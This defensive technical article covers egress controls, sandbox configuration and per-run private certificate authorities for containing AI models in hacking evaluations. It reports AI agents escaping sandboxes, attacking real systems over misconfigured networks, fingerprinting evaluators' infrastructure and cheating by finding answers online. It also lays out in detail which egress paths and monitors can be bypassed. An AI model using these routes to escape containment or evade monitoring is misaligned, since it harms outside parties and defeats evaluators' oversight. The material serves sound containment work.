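# Network egress controls and internal certificate authorities in AI hacking evaluations

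## How an isolated hacking test is connected, and what can leave it

Network egress controls are the rules that decide which traffic may leave a computer network. AI developers and government institutes depend on them when they test how well a model can hack. The testers place the model in a simulated network, tell it to break into the machines there, and record whether it succeeds. The model attacks whatever it finds, so the test is harmless only if everything it can reach is part of the exercise. With even one open path to the internet, it could attack real companies. Many simulated networks also have an internal certificate authority, which issues certificates that machines use to prove their identity. Only machines in the exercise accept these certificates, which let encrypted connections work as they would outside the network.

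### The parts of a test

Hacking evaluations usually take the capture-the-flag (CTF) format. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a version in which the model receives a fictional scenario and learns that a secret piece of text, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model must break into that machine and retrieve the flag, by any method. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI laboratories, gives the model a goal, a description of the environment, instructions for its tools and a limited number of turns. Some challenges involve a single vulnerable program. Others take place in a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines that resembles a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses such ranges, according to its *Incident Report*.

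The model runs outside the simulated network. A program called the harness sends it the task, then repeatedly receives a command from the model, runs it in the sandbox and returns the output until the run ends. The sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine from which the commands reach the target machines. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this arrangement in Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, which stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* also separates the harness from the sandbox, and keeps credentials, approvals and audit logs on the harness side.

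This arrangement means an "isolated" test is never wholly offline. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the manual for the evaluation organisation METR's testing platform, Hawk, describes the different network access that the sandbox and the harness have. The sandbox has no key to the model, and its outbound traffic is blocked unless someone permits it. The harness, which METR calls the runner, has open internet access because it must call the model and install software.

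The last part is the scorer. Irregular's flag is an unguessable string, usually random hexadecimal characters, and a run succeeds when the string appears anywhere in a command, the command's output or the model's own text. Scoring therefore needs no human judgement, and a flag the model obtained in a way the designers didn't foresee counts as much as one obtained by the intended attack.

Released models normally come with cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking requests. Testers switch them off for these evaluations because a blocked request shows how well the filter works but little about what the model can do. OpenAI runs its ExploitGym test without them to estimate the most a model can do. Anthropic's models also ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, though they kept their safety training, and Anthropic accepts that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly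 contained. Safety therefore depends more on the network boundary in these tests than it does in ordinary use, where the filters also provide protection.

### The path of one request

When a command in the sandbox fetches a web page over an encrypted connection, the program must first turn a name, such as example.com, into a numeric address. It sends the name to the domain name system (DNS) server specified in the sandbox's settings. A private server that holds records only for the exercise's machines cannot resolve any other name, and most programs then stop. This does not block a connection made directly to a numeric address, because it needs no lookup. On the most restrictive of METR's networks, the sandbox never receives a real address. The host machine answers lookups with placeholders, and a proxy outside the sandbox makes the actual connection, to permitted destinations only.

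Once it has an address, the operating system checks its routing table to find the next machine on the way. If the operators have removed the outward route, or the network card itself, the packet cannot be sent. This control is crude but among the hardest to get around from inside the sandbox. However, if the sandbox can still reach a neighbouring machine that has its own outward route and passes requests along, requests can get out through that machine.

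A firewall then compares the packet's addresses, protocol and port (the number that identifies the kind of service) with a list of rules. Under a deny-by-default rule set, it drops every connection that the rules do not permit, and the permitted destinations form the allowlist. Black Hills Information Security's *Insufficient Egress Filtering*, a guide by a company that tests clients' defences, recommends rules as narrow as the work allows, so a machine that talks to one remote address should get a rule for only that address. Rules that check only the port provide much less protection, because a program can send a different protocol through the port that web traffic uses.

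Even a narrow rule restricts only the destination of traffic, not its content. Docker, a widely used container system, documents this limit in its own filtering proxy, which restricts the domains a program can contact but does not inspect the traffic. Data can therefore still leave through an allowed host. METR says its network rules do not prevent this, and gives the example of an upload to a package index.

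Once the connection is open, the two ends perform the handshake of TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The client sends the name of the server it wants, the server sends a certificate, and the two agree on encryption keys. A filter can usually read the server name and cut the connection if that name is not on the allowlist. After the handshake, the filter sees only encrypted data.

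An operator who wants to control more than the server's name needs TLS interception. A proxy decrypts the sandbox's traffic, applies its rules, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Hawk's proxy does this for sandboxes at its strict level. By default, it allows only requests that fetch data and carry at most one byte of content, so a program can download from a permitted site but cannot upload in the ordinary way. For example, a program can copy a code repository from GitHub but cannot send changes back. METR acknowledges that data can still leave in the path, the query or a header of a permitted request.

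Finally, the client checks the certificate's name, dates, and signature, which must come from an authority the client accepts. If the sandbox accepts only the exercise's own authority, a program that performs this check will refuse a real website even if every earlier control has failed. This barrier is weak because the check happens inside the sandbox, where the model chooses which commands to run. Many download tools have an option to skip the check, and unencrypted requests don't use certificates. A valid certificate also ties an encryption key only to a name, so it doesn't show whether the server belongs to the exercise.

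### Certificate authorities and trust stores

A certificate authority (CA) signs certificates, each of which states that a particular key belongs to a particular name. A program can't know every website's key in advance, so it relies on a short list of root authorities, called its trust store. It accepts a certificate if the signatures lead back to one of those roots, often through an intermediate authority whose own certificate the root has signed.

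A public CA's root certificate comes with ordinary operating systems and browsers. Before signing a certificate, a public CA checks that the applicant controls the domain name. Anyone can create a private CA with free software and sign certificates for any name, but only machines whose operators have added its root to their trust stores will accept them. An internal-only CA is a private CA that only the machines inside one network accept. Certificates from public and private CAs look much the same, but far more machines have a public CA's root in their trust stores.

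Adding a private root certificate to a machine leaves the public ones in place. The machine then accepts certificates from both the simulated company's servers and real websites, so a private CA blocks nothing unless the operators also remove the public roots.

A single machine can also hold several trust stores. Hawk configures programs to trust its proxy's certificate authority through settings that name a certificate file. According to METR, a browser with its own store ignores this file and can't reach encrypted sites through the proxy, while some other programs read both the file and a system directory, so they still accept any roots already in that directory. The proxy uses its own separate set of roots to check real websites.

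Certificates and name-server settings can also reveal where a program is running. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports an experiment in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox whose only outside links were internal proxies to language models, and told it to find out what it could. Domain names in the network configuration and TLS certificates revealed the institute's identity. A username in the DNS settings led the agent to an employee's full name.

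### Paths that "no internet" has to cover

Web requests are only one way out of an isolated test. AISI's sandboxing protocol rates isolation separately for tools, the host machine and the network, and a setting that blocks web traffic may leave paths open in any of the three. The main paths are listed below.

- IPv4 and IPv6: many machines have an address under both the older and the newer version of the internet protocol, and a firewall may keep separate rules for each. A complete block on IPv4 can then leave IPv6 open. Hawk's proxy looks up IPv4 addresses only, so a host that has nothing but an IPv6 address is out of its reach.
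- Forwarded name lookups: if the internal name server passes unknown names to public servers, the query itself leaves the network, along with any text that someone has put into the name. Black Hills Information Security counts DNS among the protocols that intruders commonly use for covert communication. Published examples of firewall rules often leave lookups open all the same. The one in Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a guide to a common network-control program, permits connections to a single outside host but allows every DNS query. An example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, lets a sandbox look up GitHub while it refuses the connection.
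- Package installation: a model often needs software that the sandbox lacks, and the public registries are on the internet. A package mirror or proxy is an internal server that supplies the software instead. OpenAI used such servers so that its containers would not contact public registries directly. A server that fetches packages on demand has an internet connection of its own, which puts it on both sides of the boundary.
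- Cloud metadata services: a rented machine in a data centre can query a fixed internal address for facts about itself, in some set-ups including temporary credentials for the operator's account. That address is not on the internet, so a block on internet traffic may miss it. METR denies it to every sandbox by a separate rule.
- Shared storage: files can cross a boundary without any network. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect manual, warns that an agent with write access to a folder on the host could rewrite a configuration file and give later runs more privileges than anyone intended. Inspect refuses writable host folders unless the operator overrides the refusal.
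- The management network: the harness needs a way to deliver its commands. In Hawk most sandboxes receive them through the control interface of Kubernetes, and the sandbox's network rules do not touch that route. The traffic must run one way, since a sandbox that could issue commands there might change the machines around it. AISI also names Docker's control socket as something that can give an agent access to the host.
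- Neighbouring sandboxes: laboratories run many tests at once on shared machines. Hawk's rules let a sandbox contact only the containers of its own run, and METR cautions that nothing else in the cluster separates them. Ordinary containers also share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and code that takes over the kernel controls everything on that host. METR's *Isolation Levels* therefore recommends hardened alternatives that put a boundary in between.

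None of these rules apply to tools that run outside the sandbox. Some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, and METR advises testers to treat enabling one of these tools as granting network access. A model with web search can send queries to the internet even if its sandbox has no network access. Inspect's network block applies only to processes inside the container, so a custom tool can use the harness's connection. Docker's sandboxes have a similar exception for local tool servers, which Docker says run on the host.

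### Mistake, flaw and permission

A misconfigured setting can give a model internet access during a test by leaving open a path that the operators believe is closed. The model can then use the connection without breaking out of the sandbox, as Claude models did in exercises run by Irregular in 2026, according to Anthropic. Testing every path from inside the sandbox before the run could have revealed the opening.

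In a sandbox escape, the operators have configured the boundary as they intended, but the model uses a flaw to cross it. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 through a previously unknown vulnerability in an internal package server. Reviewing the settings would not reveal such a flaw, so protection has to come from another barrier that does not depend on the same software.

Operators may also grant internet access on purpose. In a range that AISI ran that same month, models could use the open internet to download tools. A stronger sandbox would have made no difference while they had that permission, because there was no boundary to the internet for them to cross. The remaining safeguards in such a test are limits on which destinations the model may contact and a person who watches the traffic and can stop the run.

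## Deny-by-default networking in the Inspect sandboxes

AISI's Inspect is a good system for studying these controls because its settings are public and many evaluators use it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, switched from its own framework to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because of Inspect's secure sandboxes, according to AISI. By default, an Inspect sandbox that runs on Docker has no network access, but a small, ordinary change to a configuration file can connect it to the internet.

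### Why the sandbox needs no route to the model

Inspect calls the model from outside the sandbox and passes in only the model's commands, so the sandbox needs no connection to the model's provider. The operators can cut the sandbox off from the network completely and the test still works.

An agent program that runs inside the sandbox is harder to isolate because it has to make its own calls to the model. OpenClaw's only outside connections were proxies to language models, but it still worked out part of AISI's cloud infrastructure and a timeline of AISI's research activity.

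A harness outside the sandbox can still be attacked, because it has to read whatever the sandbox returns, and the model controls much of that text. AISI expects that sandboxed agents may in future try to reach Inspect's own program through injection attacks, in which data contains hidden instructions or code. METR limits what an attacker could gain this way by giving Hawk's runner a short-lived token for an internal gateway, and never the provider's key. But the sandbox's network rules would not apply to a model that took over the runner.

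### The Docker sandbox

Docker Compose starts a group of containers from a text file that lists each container and its networks. If a test has no Compose file, Inspect generates one with the setting `network_mode: none`. Docker then gives the container no network interface, so a program inside can't look up a hostname, connect to an outside address or reach another container over the network.

Authors who write their own Compose file lose this protection unless they repeat the setting. According to AISI, the custom file replaces the generated one, and Docker Compose by default creates a network with outbound internet access. An author who adds a file only to raise a memory limit could therefore connect the test to the internet by accident. Inspect also automatically uses a Compose file if the test's folder contains one. Individual challenges within a test can have their own files, which take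 precedence over the test's file, so confirming that a test is isolated requires reading all of them.

A container with no network suits a challenge that involves a single vulnerable program. When several machines have to communicate, authors can use an internal network, which connects the containers to each other but not to anything outside. For a test that needs the internet, AISI recommends omitting the network setting, which gives the containers outbound access on their own network. Setting `network_mode: bridge` also allows outbound access, but it puts the containers on Docker's built-in network, which they may share with unrelated containers on the same machine.

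Many tests can run without a live connection if their authors install the software in advance. The no-network setting applies only while the container runs, so Docker can still download packages when it builds the image, the stored file system from which the container starts. For machines without internet access at build time, Inspect has an option to skip the build and check that every image is already present. If one is missing, Inspect stops with an error before the first run. Authors can also specify an image by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents, so that a publisher's update doesn't change the test without their knowledge.

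Inspect's list of sandboxes also includes "local", which provides no isolation. It runs the model's commands directly on the tester's computer, under the tester's account.

### The Kubernetes sandbox

Larger evaluations often run on a cluster, a group of machines that Kubernetes manages. AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* introduces the plugin that connects Inspect to such a cluster. AISI designed the plugin around its own infrastructure, so other organisations may have to adapt it. METR uses the plugin in Hawk, whose manual describes the network rules in detail.

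Hawk converts each sandbox's definition into policies for Cilium, which controls the connections that each container may open. By default, a container can reach the cluster's DNS server and the other containers in its own sandbox, and Cilium blocks everything else. Evaluation authors can permit further destinations for each evaluation by listing domain names, IP address ranges, or predefined groups. One such group, "world", covers everything outside the cluster, so including it by mistake makes a narrow list of domains pointless. Hawk doesn't test these restrictions before a run, so METR advises operators to generate the final settings and check them for destinations they didn't mean to permit.

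The same Compose file can have opposite effects on the two systems, as the table below shows. A file that keeps a sandbox offline on Kubernetes may give it network access on Docker.

| Setting in the author's Compose file | Docker sandbox | Kubernetes sandbox in Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| `network_mode: none` for a container | No network | No network, including DNS |
| An internal network | Only containers on the same network | Only containers on the same network |
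| Nothing about networks | Outbound internet access | Other containers in the sandbox, but no internet |
| `network_mode: bridge` for a container | Outbound internet access through Docker's built-in network | Outbound internet access for the whole sandbox |

Hawk can't give internet access to only one container in a sandbox. If an author gives the attacker's machine internet access, the targets get it too, except for any container set to have no network. Hawk rejects a file that gives one container internet access and another only an internal network, because it can't satisfy both settings.

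Hawk also has two isolation levels. At the standard level, the task's author controls the list. At the strict level, the person who configures the evaluation controls it, and Hawk won't start a task that specifies its own DNS server, turns off its network policies, or requests internet access when the configuration permits none. The strict level is safer when evaluators run challenges written by other people, because a mistake in someone else's file can't open the network.

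None of these controls help when operators permit access to the whole internet, as AISI did in the range involved in its July 2026 incident. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires a justification before granting internet access.

### Rating tools, host and network

AISI's Sandboxing Toolkit combines the Docker and Kubernetes sandboxes with a third, for the virtual-machine system Proxmox, and a protocol for choosing between them. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes:

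- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can execute code.
- Host isolation stops the model from escaping to the machine that runs the sandbox, or compromising it.
- Network isolation controls how the model can interact with other systems, including the internet.

Evaluators need to consider each axis separately because strength on one doesn't make up for weakness on another. A container with no network is still a poor sandbox if the model can reach the host through Docker's control socket. A model in a virtual machine with excellent host isolation can still attack real companies if the network is open. Hacking tests are particularly demanding because the model needs a shell in which it can run any program. Evaluators can't restrict its tools much without changing what they are measuring, so they depend more on host isolation and network controls.

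AISI intends senior staff responsible for an evaluation to agree its safeguards with the technical leads case by case, and the toolkit doesn't prescribe one configuration for every test. AISI recommends Docker as the easy starting point, Kubernetes for more complex environments, and Proxmox for high-risk evaluations that need strong isolation between virtual machines. When AISI released the toolkit, its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, although it was also running tests of deliberate escape.

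### A worked example

Suppose an exercise has three machines. The model's commands run on an attacker machine, a web server runs a vulnerable application, and a database holds the flag. The intended solution is to break into the web server and use it to reach the database.

The author creates two internal networks. One joins the attacker machine to the web server, and the other joins the web server to the database. Before the run, Inspect copies the flag onto the database machine. The only connections the exercise needs are these:

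| From | To | Purpose | What permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker machine | Web server | Web requests, port 443 | Both are on the first internal network |
| Web server | Database | Database queries, port 5432 | Both are on the second internal network |
| Each machine | The exercise's name server | Lookups of the exercise's own names | The name server is available on both networks |
| Harness | Any of the three machines | Commands and files | The sandbox's control interface, outside both networks |

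Everything else is closed by default, including a direct connection from the attacker machine to the database. The web server is on both networks, so a model that takes it over can reach the database, as the author intended. The model can't reach the internet, because neither network connects to it.

Two containers on a shared Docker network can connect to each other on any port and in either direction, not only on the ports in the table. An author who wants to prevent this needs additional firewall rules. The freedom is often useful in a hacking exercise because many attacks make the compromised server open a connection back to the attacker.

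If a program on the attacker machine looks up a public name, the exercise's name server replies that the name doesn't exist, unless the server forwards unknown names to public DNS. If it does, the program receives a real address. The program still can't connect to that address, but the lookup has left the network. Hawk lets an ordinary sandbox use the cluster's DNS server by default, so Hawk's operators need to know how that server handles public names.

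A program can also skip the lookup and connect directly to a public address. On Docker, the connection fails because an internal network has no route to the outside. On Kubernetes, the machine that runs the container may well have such a route, but Cilium drops the connection because no rule permits it. The model then receives an error, or the attempt times out.

A run can't connect to a neighbouring run's web server, even if it has the same name as its own, because Inspect creates a separate sandbox for each run and the neighbour's server isn't on either of this run's networks. In Hawk, Cilium lets a container contact only containers labelled with the same release name, which is unique to the run. Allowing internet access doesn't change this, because the "world" group excludes the other containers in the cluster. Cilium applies the rules of the container that opens the connection, so the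 protection depends on those rules being correct.

### What an allowlist leaves open

If the attacker machine has to download tools during the run, the evaluation author can permit a few domains. This is much safer than opening the whole internet, but a domain name is an imprecise way to describe what the model may reach.

Standard Kubernetes policies can't match domain names, but Cilium adds that ability. Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates it with two sandboxes with different identities. One can copy a repository from GitHub, while the same command fails in the other until the operator adds a second policy. To apply a domain rule, Cilium observes the answers to DNS lookups and permits the addresses in them for a limited time. A program that gets an address some other way may therefore fail to reach even a permitted site.

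The larger problem is that many websites share an address because they use the same hosting company. A filter that checks only the address can't allow one of these sites without allowing the others. On one type of Hawk network, Cilium therefore also checks the server name in the TLS handshake, or the equivalent header in an unencrypted request. A technique called domain fronting can defeat even this check, by putting a permitted name in the handshake and the name of another site at the same hosting company in the encrypted request. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can detect this by comparing the two names.

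A permitted name might also resolve to a private address inside the operator's network. Hawk's proxy refuses to connect to private addresses, whatever name the sandbox requested. At the strict level it also refuses wildcards, which would permit every name under a domain, so each host must be listed by its exact name. This makes the list safer but longer. Downloading from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, for example, requires listing two additional hosts that deliver the files.

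A network policy's default matters as much as its list of exceptions. OpenSandbox, another sandbox system, includes one example policy that denies everything except the listed destinations and another that permits everything except Bing's domains. The second leaves the rest of the web open, so a model could use a different search engine.

Even if the filter works perfectly, a permitted site may contain the answers. Permitting GitHub for one tool, for example, also gives the model access to any solutions people have posted there. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched transcripts of its past evaluations and found models that had used the internet to find walkthroughs and answers for capture-the-flag challenges. A model that succeeds this way has shown that it can find a solution online, so its score is little evidence of whether it can hack.

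Read-only access doesn't solve this, since reading an answer is an ordinary download. METR lets operators restrict requests by path as well as by host, so they can permit one organisation's repositories on GitHub and block the rest. Putting the tools into the image before the run is simpler and leaves nothing to search. It's also worth reviewing the transcripts, as AISI does by hand for all its published capability evaluations. To its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected the results. A review after the run can correct the score, but it can't undo a request that has already reached a real website.

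The model can also send data out and affect other people through a permitted site that accepts files or comments. Docker's *Network policies* describes a separate product for coding agents that blocks direct non-web connections, but this doesn't stop such uploads. Hawk's limits on request types are stricter, but in most configurations they don't apply if the operator permits every domain. The sandbox then has no proxy, so its requests aren't logged either.

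Some permitted sites require a password or access token, which a model could misuse. Hawk's proxy can add the token to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, so that the model never receives it. METR warns that this fails if the site returns the request's headers in its reply, because the headers will include the token. Operators therefore have to specify which paths may receive it.

Finally, the model can attack a permitted service itself, as OpenAI's agents did with the internal package proxy. An allowlist containing only this proxy would have looked strict but still left it open to attack.

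### Where to enforce the rules

Docker and Cilium both rely on the host's kernel to enforce the rules in the worked example, normally on the same machine as the containers. If the model escapes from its container and gains full control of the host, it can change or delete the rules.

AISI tested models on SandboxEscapeBench, a set of challenges that range from an exposed Docker control socket to multi-step attacks on the kernel. Advanced models could reliably escape from common misconfigurations when told to try. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but doesn't check that the operators have installed security updates. AISI advises against relying on a restricted user account inside the container, because a capable model may obtain administrator rights there.

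Operators can make an escape harder by separating the sandbox from the host's kernel. They can use gVisor, a program that handles the sandbox's system calls itself, so an attack written for the host's kernel reaches gVisor's substitute instead. They can also run the sandbox in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. METR uses one of these options at its strict level, but none of them supports graphics processors. A container that needs a graphics processor therefore runs without the extra boundary, and only if the operator permits the exception.

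A virtual machine also lets the operators enforce the network rules outside the environment the model runs in. On Hawk's most restrictive network, the virtual machine has no network card, and every connection passes to a proxy outside it. Even a model that becomes administrator of the virtual machine cannot loosen the rules. However, the proxy runs on the same physical or rented host as the virtual machine, so a model that escaped and took over the host would control the proxy as well.

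A gateway on a separate machine protects against this. All traffic from the sandbox hosts has to pass through it, and the hosts can't change its rules. If the model takes over a host, the gateway still drops traffic to destinations that are not on its own list. The gateway needs filtering rules to do this. METR's outbound traffic leaves through a gateway that translates addresses, so all the sandboxes share one public address, but address translation doesn't restrict where the traffic goes.

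The gateway has less information than the host about which sandbox sent a request, and a model that controlled the host could imitate any sandbox on it. The gateway therefore has to apply one allowlist to the whole host, which must include every destination that any run there needs. If one run needs GitHub, a model that escapes from an offline run on the same host could reach GitHub too. Operators can avoid this by putting offline tests on separate hosts, where the gateway blocks all internet traffic. The three-machine exercise needs no outside connection, so it should run on such a host.

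The harness complicates this arrangement because it has to reach the model's provider. In a simple Docker installation, Inspect and the containers run on the same computer, so a gateway that blocked all of that computer's traffic would stop the test. A model that took over the computer would also gain the harness's internet connection and API key. Inspect can instead use Docker on a remote machine, which lets the gateway allow the harness's calls to the provider and block all traffic from the machine that runs the sandboxes.

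The best gateway for an offline test is a simple packet filter. A proxy that decrypts requests can apply finer rules, but it needs much more code, which the model can attack. A proxy can also distort the test. Some Hawk sandboxes reach the internet only through a proxy that accepts each connection before contacting the destination, so a port scan shows every port as open. Port scanning is a normal early step in an attack, and a model that gets false results may fail a challenge it could otherwise have solved.

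## Private certificate authorities in simulated networks

The three-machine exercise needs no internet connection, but its web server still needs a certificate. Medium and large organisations may have thousands or even tens of thousands of TLS server certificates, according to NIST, the US standards agency, and they use them on private services as well as public websites. A simulated company without HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, would therefore be unrealistic.

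Ordinary software also stops working when certificates are missing or invalid. By default, the download tools curl and wget refuse to connect if they can't trace a server's certificate to an authority in their trust store. *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, an article by the hosting company ITLDC, lists package managers, container builds, backups and monitoring agents among the programs that can fail for this reason. A range's designer could turn certificate checks off everywhere, but then no machine in the range would reject a certificate from outside the exercise.

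A public CA can't issue certificates for a fictional company on a sealed network, because the company has no registered domain and the network has no connection over which to prove control of one. Test certificates from a public CA can also cause problems outside the test. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina CA, a public authority, issued twelve certificates for the address of Cloudflare's DNS service without permission, apparently for internal testing. Any machine with Fina's root in its trust store could have accepted them as genuine. Machines outside the test would not have trusted the same certificates if a private CA had signed them.

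### Exercise internets that issue their own certificates

Carnegie Mellon University's TopGen and GreyBox have long supplied simulated internets for offline training. According to the TopGen manual, setup begins with running a script on a machine with internet access to copy a list of real websites. Copying Wikipedia's site alone takes about 15 minutes, and a long list can take weeks. TopGen then creates what the manual calls an "in-game" certificate authority and signs a certificate for every copied site. One host serves all of the sites and impersonates Google's public name servers at their real addresses. Participants who install the authority's certificate can open the copied sites over HTTPS without a browser warning.

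GreyBox adds a model of the internet's backbone, with 69 simulated routers and delays based on the real distances between them. *The SEED Internet Emulator and Its Applications in Cybersecurity Education* (2022) lists it among the simulators that run on one or a few computers and so cost far less than a cyber range built from real equipment. The default network map is self-contained, but a second map connects the simulation to a network port on the host so other machines can join.

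According to the *GreyBox* manual, programs inside the simulation that query Google's name-server address reach TopGen's imitation, while programs outside it that query the same address reach Google if the host still has internet access. A program started outside the simulation by mistake would therefore reach the real internet, with the same settings and no error message. A trust store that held only the exercise's root would expose this mistake at the first HTTPS request. TopGen's instructions tell users to add the exercise's root but have no step for removing the public ones.

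Tests of security products use private authorities too. ATT&CK Evaluations, a programme that runs simulated attacks against such products, created root, intermediate and server certificates for one scenario to imitate a validly issued certificate, according to its *Self Signed Certificate Authority*. The document's instructions include installing the authority on the simulated company's Windows domain. The programme's *Certificates for ER6* describes the same method in a later round.

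All these exercises use the private authority to make the simulation convincing. No AI laboratory or evaluator appears to have published its use of an internal-only CA to keep a hacking test away from the internet, though some may use the method without having said so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out detailed practices for outside organisations that test its models, and none of them concerns certificates. METR's Hawk installs a private authority in its sandboxes, but only so that its proxy can decrypt their traffic. The design below combines parts that others have documented separately, and no published evidence shows how well the combination works with an AI model.

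### Building an authority for one run

Before the sandbox starts, a script creates a signing key and a root certificate for that run alone. Cloudflare (2026) similarly gives each of its commercial sandboxes its own short-lived CA and private key, although it does so to decrypt traffic. With a separate root for each run, a key stolen in one run is useless in the next. Separate roots also help reveal leaks between neighbouring sandboxes, because a program that reaches another run's web server will reject its certificate. The root's name shouldn't include the evaluator's name, since certificates were among the clues that revealed AISI to the OpenClaw agent.

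The signing key has to stay outside the sandbox and off every machine in the exercise. The model's task is to break into those machines, so the operators should expect it to obtain whatever is stored on them. With the key, it could impersonate any exercise server to the others and perhaps reach the flag by a route the author never meant to test. TopGen keeps its authority's files on the host that serves the simulated websites. That is convenient for training people, but the key shouldn't be there in this kind of test. The harness isn't an ideal place for it either, because the harness reads text that the model controls. If the author knows every server in advance, the script can sign all the certificates and delete the key before the run.

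Each server receives its own certificate and matching private key. The model may well copy the key when it breaks into the server, so the certificate has to limit what the key can do. *RFC 5280* (Cooper et al., 2008), the internet standard for certificates, defines a field called basic constraints that marks whether a certificate belongs to an authority. Without that mark, programs must not accept the key's signature on other certificates. The model can then use a stolen key to impersonate that one server, but not to create a valid certificate for another.

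Certificates should expire soon after the run. According to Anthropic, the runs in which Claude models attacked real systems involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a lifetime of two or three days would cover runs of that length. Short lifetimes matter more in a sealed network because programs there can't use a public service to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. Some ranges set their clocks to a fictional date, and their certificates must be valid on that date.

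### Removing the public roots

Next, the script installs the new root on every machine and removes all other roots. Since one machine can hold several trust stores, it's easy to miss one, as an incident in October 2026 showed. eMudhra, a public CA in India, had created eight intermediate certificates with keys so weak that anyone could calculate them. Browser makers and Apple blocked the certificates within days, but iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* confirmed that the copy of curl built into macOS still accepted them, because it reads its own file of roots.

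The suggested fix for curl was to delete two roots from that file, eMudhra's and Sectigo's. Sectigo is another CA that had also signed the weak keys. Authorities often sign each other's certificates, so deleting a few roots may leave another chain intact. In a range it's safer to replace the whole list. The operators then have to test every program separately, because curl may still accept a public site that the browser rejects. They also need to test again after installing software, because some packages contain a fresh list of public roots.

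### Restricting the names it may sign

An ordinary root CA can issue certificates for any name, including google.com. If someone copied its certificate into a shared image or installed it on a tester's laptop used outside the exercise, whoever held the signing key could impersonate real websites to that machine. Name constraints, a field in the CA's certificate, reduce this danger by listing permitted names, excluded names, or both for the certificates it issues. A name that matches both lists is excluded.

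Suppose the exercise's web server is called `portal.corp.test`. The ending `.test` is reserved for testing, so nobody can register a real website under it. The CA's certificate permits `corp.test`. Under RFC 5280, this covers `corp.test` itself and any name formed by adding labels to its left. A program that applies the rule will accept the CA's certificates for `portal.corp.test` and reject any for `example.com` or `othercorp.test`.

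A constraint on DNS names doesn't cover certificates for IP addresses, because under the standard a constraint applies only to names of its own type. *Technically Constrained TLS Subordinate CA Name Constraints*, from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, requires a constrained authority to cover both types. For each, the authority must either list what is permitted or, if it doesn't need that type, exclude it entirely. An exercise whose machines use only hostnames can exclude all IPv4 and IPv6 addresses.

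It is safer to put the constraint in an intermediate certificate than in the root, because some programs take only the name and key from a root and ignore any limits written there. RFC 5280 defines the constraint as a limit on the certificates that come after the one containing it in the chain. The root signs the intermediate, and the intermediate signs the server certificates. The intermediate should also have a path length of zero, which prevents it from creating further authorities. The script can delete the root's key as soon as the root has signed the intermediate.

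A CA under name constraints can still sign a certificate for a forbidden name such as google.com, and only the program that receives the certificate can enforce the limit (Tweedale, 2019, *X.509 Name Constraints and FreeIPA*). Older programs may not understand the constraints, so RFC 5280 requires the CA to mark them as critical. A program that doesn't understand a critical constraint must reject any certificate to which it applies. The CA/Browser Forum lets public CAs omit the mark for compatibility with old applications. An evaluator who chooses every program in the range has less need for that exception.

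Name constraints also catch a design mistake that occurred in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, where the fictional target had the same name as a real website. If a range's designer chooses a name outside `corp.test`, the server's certificate fails the first time it is tested, and the designer has to pick another name before the run. Ranges that copy real websites can't use such a narrow rule. For example, TopGen's authority has to sign for Wikipedia's name because the exercise includes a copy of the site.

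### Two handshakes

Suppose the model uses a download tool on the attacker machine to request a page from `https://portal.corp.test`. The tool checks certificates as usual, and its trust store contains only the exercise's root certificate.

1. The exercise's name server returns the web server's private address, and the tool connects to it on port 443.
2. The tool sends the name `portal.corp.test`. The server returns its own certificate and the intermediate one.
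3. The tool confirms that the name matches and that both certificates are in date. It then follows the signatures from the server's certificate to the intermediate and on to the root in its trust store, and finds the name within the permitted range.
4. The server proves that it has the matching private key by signing part of the handshake.
5. The tool sends its request over the encrypted connection, and the page arrives.

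Suppose someone has left outbound traffic open by mistake, the name server forwards public lookups, and the model requests `https://example.com`. The tool gets a real address, connects, and sends the name as before. The public server returns a genuine certificate with the right name and valid dates. The tool follows the signatures up to a public root, which is missing from its trust store, so it closes the connection and reports an unknown issuer.

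The failure occurs before the tool sends its web request, so the public site never receives the page address, a password or an uploaded file. Some information still leaves the network, because the name lookup goes to a public server and the site receives the evaluator's IP address and the hostname the tool requested.

An error about the certificate's issuer is also useful as an alarm, because it means that some server responded. If the firewall had worked, the tool would have received no certificate and would have reported a timeout or an unreachable network. The harness already records what each command returns, so a monitor can search for this error and stop the run. An exercise server with a faulty certificate can cause the same error, so it is worth testing all the exercise servers beforehand and logging the name the tool requested.

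The alarm shouldn't depend on the model's judgement, because Claude Mythos 5 treated genuine certificates as evidence that its environment was fake. It can't depend entirely on the harness either, since a script may discard error messages. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts certificates, so a network sensor can't read them on connections that use it. The sensor can usually still read the requested hostname, and a record of any connection to a public address is enough to raise the alarm.

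### What the certificate check adds to a firewall

The table shows what happens when a program in the sandbox tries to open a public website over HTTPS and no proxy decrypts the traffic.

| Outbound traffic | Roots in the trust store | Program checks the certificate | Program skips the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Exercise root only | No connection | No connection |
| Blocked | Exercise root and public roots | No connection | No connection |
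| Open | Exercise root only | The site answers, but the program rejects its certificate and reports an unknown issuer | The page loads |
| Open | Exercise root and public roots | The page loads without an error | The page loads |

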